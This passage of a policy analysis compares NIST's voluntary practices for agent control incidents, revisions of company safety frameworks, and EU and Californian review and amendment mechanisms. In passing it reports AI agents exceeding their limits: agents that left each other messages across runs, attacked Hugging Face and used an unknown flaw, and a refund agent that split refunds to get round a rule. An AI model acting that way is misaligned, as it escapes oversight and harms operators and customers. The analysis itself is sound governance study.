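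| Report | Any reports that the law requires, voluntary reports to NIST and the NSA, and public disclosure as early as feasible where appropriate | Detection by others |

All ten are voluntary, and NIST calls the text a "voluntary document". CISA (2026) released joint guidance on adopting agents earlier, on 1 May, with the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, so National Law Review is wrong to present the NIST text as the first government effort to help people manage the risks of AI agents.

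The practices apply to an "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. Near misses have their own definition, so that operators can also learn from events that did no harm. Because the definition of an incident includes implicit policies, it can cover actions that an outdated rule permits. Version 1 of the refund rule permitted each half of a split refund, so the agent broke no explicit limit, but it defeated the shop's plain intention. The document's examples of incidents include unauthorised payments.

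An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If a fraudster hides instructions in an email and a refund agent obeys them, the payment isn't a control incident, even though the customer and the shop may lose as much as they would in one. This definition suits a document about agents that depart from their task by themselves. TechRadar objects that it leaves out much of what companies using agents have to deal with, and that the listed monitoring layers omit the accounts and access tokens through which deployed agents act. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, not those whose systems the agents might enter.

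It is unclear whether the practices would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The advice to have a shutdown policy for unintended activity is directly relevant to the decision of 27 June. The checks before a restart might not have helped on 7 July, because the agents next used a flaw that nobody at OpenAI knew about, and the known controls could have passed a test.

The agencies had a head start because the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already asked for AI to become part of existing plans for incident response. Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented this mandate in *AI Incident Management* at a NIST workshop on 14 May. The practices followed 15 months after the plan and three months after the attack. NIST revises its general guide to incident response much more slowly. The second revision dates from 2012 and the third from 2025, according to *800-61 and potential updates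 for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026). MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST now plans to update the guide for AI and may add a part on misuse and malfunction. Workshop participants warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond.

### How companies revise their own frameworks

A company can revise its safety framework without waiting for a legislature, but revisions still tend to come after events. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set two thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with Critical capability could create new routes to severe harm and also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI announced another revision 16 months later, in August 2026. Much of the framework's text dated from 2023, according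 to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

The attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in this scheme. The model that drove it was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A safeguard that becomes mandatory at deployment doesn't cover such a model, however dangerous it proves in tests. By 18 August, OpenAI already required monitoring for training and evaluation with tools, but it had not yet revised the framework, so for several weeks an outsider reading it would have had an outdated picture of the company's rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which designated Astra the first model at the Critical level, still applied the existing thresholds on 1 September.

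In late September OpenAI proposed that developers write a *safety case* before frontier training that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's proposal applies them earlier, to training. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review the case, and each could veto the training run. The managers in charge would be accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

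A safety case could also speed up diagnosis, because the company has to write down its assumptions. If a safety case had stated that agents in separate runs could not communicate, the observation in late May would have contradicted it, and somebody would have had to explain why the run should continue. This depends on people checking new observations against the document, and OpenAI has not published any measurement of whether they do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company was using safety cases by 18 November, and accepts that such requirements slow the release of models.

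An engineer can redeploy a spending limit in minutes, but a rule that a model has to learn takes effect only as far as training succeeds. On 29 October OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and reorganised it around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that current models do not yet fully reflect the new text and that OpenAI is exploring new training methods to change that.

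### Can a promise bind if its author can change it?

A framework that its author can rewrite looks like a weak commitment, because the author has most reason to rewrite it when it would require a sacrifice. Two revisions support this concern. OpenAI had ruled out releasing any model above medium risk, but in 2025 it said it would consider releasing one with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar model (Fortune, 2025). Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

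Both changes rest on the reasoning that if one careful company stops while the others carry on, the dangerous systems will arrive anyway and the careful company will have less influence over them. This is a serious argument about what a company should do, but a company that makes it concedes that its earlier pledge held only while competitors' actions made it practical to keep. People who had relied on the pledge, such as employees or legislators who saw less need for a law, had no say in its removal.

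There are still good reasons to allow revision. Nobody in 2023 could have specified the right controls for agents that leave each other messages in a software store. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies' policies provide for updates as developers learn more about the risks. After July, OpenAI could impose stricter monitoring within weeks because it needed no one's permission. A framework that outsiders had to approve line by line would have delayed that change too.

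OpenAI's conduct since then is also partial evidence against the objection. It paused training twice and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, to its own disadvantage. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company had always promised to act if capabilities got ahead of safety. In the same week, Anthropic said that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Both companies used their own judgement, and nobody outside could have required either to decide differently.

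The objection is therefore strongest against revisions that loosen a framework. A company could still tighten its rules overnight but commit to giving, say, 90 days' notice before loosening them and to getting an independent body's approval. The same asymmetry applies when software is allowed to tighten a refund rule but not relax it. The notice period would stop a company from dropping a promise in the week it first mattered, and would do little harm if the reasons for loosening were good.

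Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year and follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A violation can cost up to $1 million. A company is therefore legally bound by its framework until it changes it, and material changes leave a public record. But the explanation may come after the change, and the maximum penalty for a violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, which by definition exceeds $500 million. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets this law and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI expects to update the framework further as its processes and legal requirements change.

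SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. The deadline does not shorten the time it takes to discover an incident. The law defines these incidents mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so an agent's access to a health insurance portal would probably not count.

### Amendment and review clauses in law

Legislation usually takes years, and much of that time comes after the vote. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The Digital Omnibus then postponed the Act's rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to December 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal.

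The Omnibus took only about eight months. The Commission proposed it in November 2025. According to a July 2026 notice in the National Law Review, it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules it delayed would have applied. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed for compliance weren't ready. Legislators can evidently act fast when a deadline is close and business wants the change. The people the rules protect have to wait longer because companies were given more time.

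The Act gives the Commission *delegated powers* so that not every update needs a new law. Under Article 7, the Commission can add or modify uses in Annex III, but only within the eight areas that the legislators chose, such as employment and law enforcement. A new use must also be at least as risky as those already listed. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then normally have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. At three harmful attempts a week, 39 would occur during three months of scrutiny, in addition to those during the drafting. Adding a new area to the list, which would probably be necessary to cover shop refunds, requires a full amendment.

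Article 112 adds *review dates*. The Commission must assess every year whether the list in Annex III and the list of banned practices need changing, and must carry out broader evaluations every four years. If harms appear at random times, the average wait is six months for a yearly review and two years for a four-yearly one. A review obliges officials to look at a question, which matters most for harms that nobody is lobbying about, but someone must then use a delegated power or propose a law to change the rules.

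SB 53 requires a review of this kind for its definitions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update terms such as "frontier model", which now means a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Suppose a developer matches the capabilities of such a model in February 2027 while staying below the threshold. The department could recommend a new definition in January 2028. If the legislature passed it that year by the ordinary procedure, it would apply from January 2029, 23 months after the problem arose. Legislators could act without waiting for the report, and a two-thirds majority can make a law take effect immediately.

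A *sunset clause* makes a rule expire unless legislators renew it. This is the surest way to get elected politicians to review a rule, but if they can't agree, the protection lapses. At three attempts a week, an eight-week gap would mean 24 attempts that the old rule might have stopped. The Commission's delegated powers have a less strict version. They run for five years from August 2024 and then renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, so deadlock leaves them in place.

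### Speed and democratic control

| Instrument | Who decides | Time it takes | Democratic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| New law | Elected legislators | Eight months for the Omnibus, over three years for the AI Act | Strongest |
| Delegated power | Officials, within limits set by law | Drafting, then usually three to six months | Legislators can object or withdraw the power |
| Review date | Officials report, others act | A year or more, plus the time to act | Depends on who acts on the report |
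| Sunset clause | Legislators, by renewing or not | Fixed in advance | Strong, but deadlock ends the rule |
| Technical standard or guidance | Experts and agencies, often with industry | 15 months for the October practices, 13 years between revisions of NIST's guide | Weak and indirect |
| Company framework | The company | Weeks to more than a year | None, apart from duties to publish |

The faster instruments mostly give elected bodies less control, but standards can be as slow as legislation and still leave voters almost no influence, because the work happens in technical committees where large companies can afford to send staff. The advantage of standards is that they can settle details a legislature can't sensibly decide, such as how to isolate a test environment. A committee of engineers still shouldn't decide which risks the public has to accept.

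Delegated powers offer the best balance for lists and thresholds that will predictably go out of date. California might have shortened the 23 months in the example by letting the department change the computing threshold itself, subject to a veto by the legislature. But lobbyists would then target the department, which attracts less public attention than the legislature. A published timetable also helps anyone who plans around it, such as a developer that trains a model just before a new threshold applies or an agent that has learned when its rules change.

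None of these instruments would have contained the three-day attack on Hugging Face. To respond that quickly, law needs its own form of emergency restriction, and the AI Act has one in Article 82. If a national authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must require the operator to deal with the risk, and it can set a deadline. The authority can act without waiting for the Act to be amended, but only once it knows about the danger. In the Medicare case, the government learned of the danger after 84 days.
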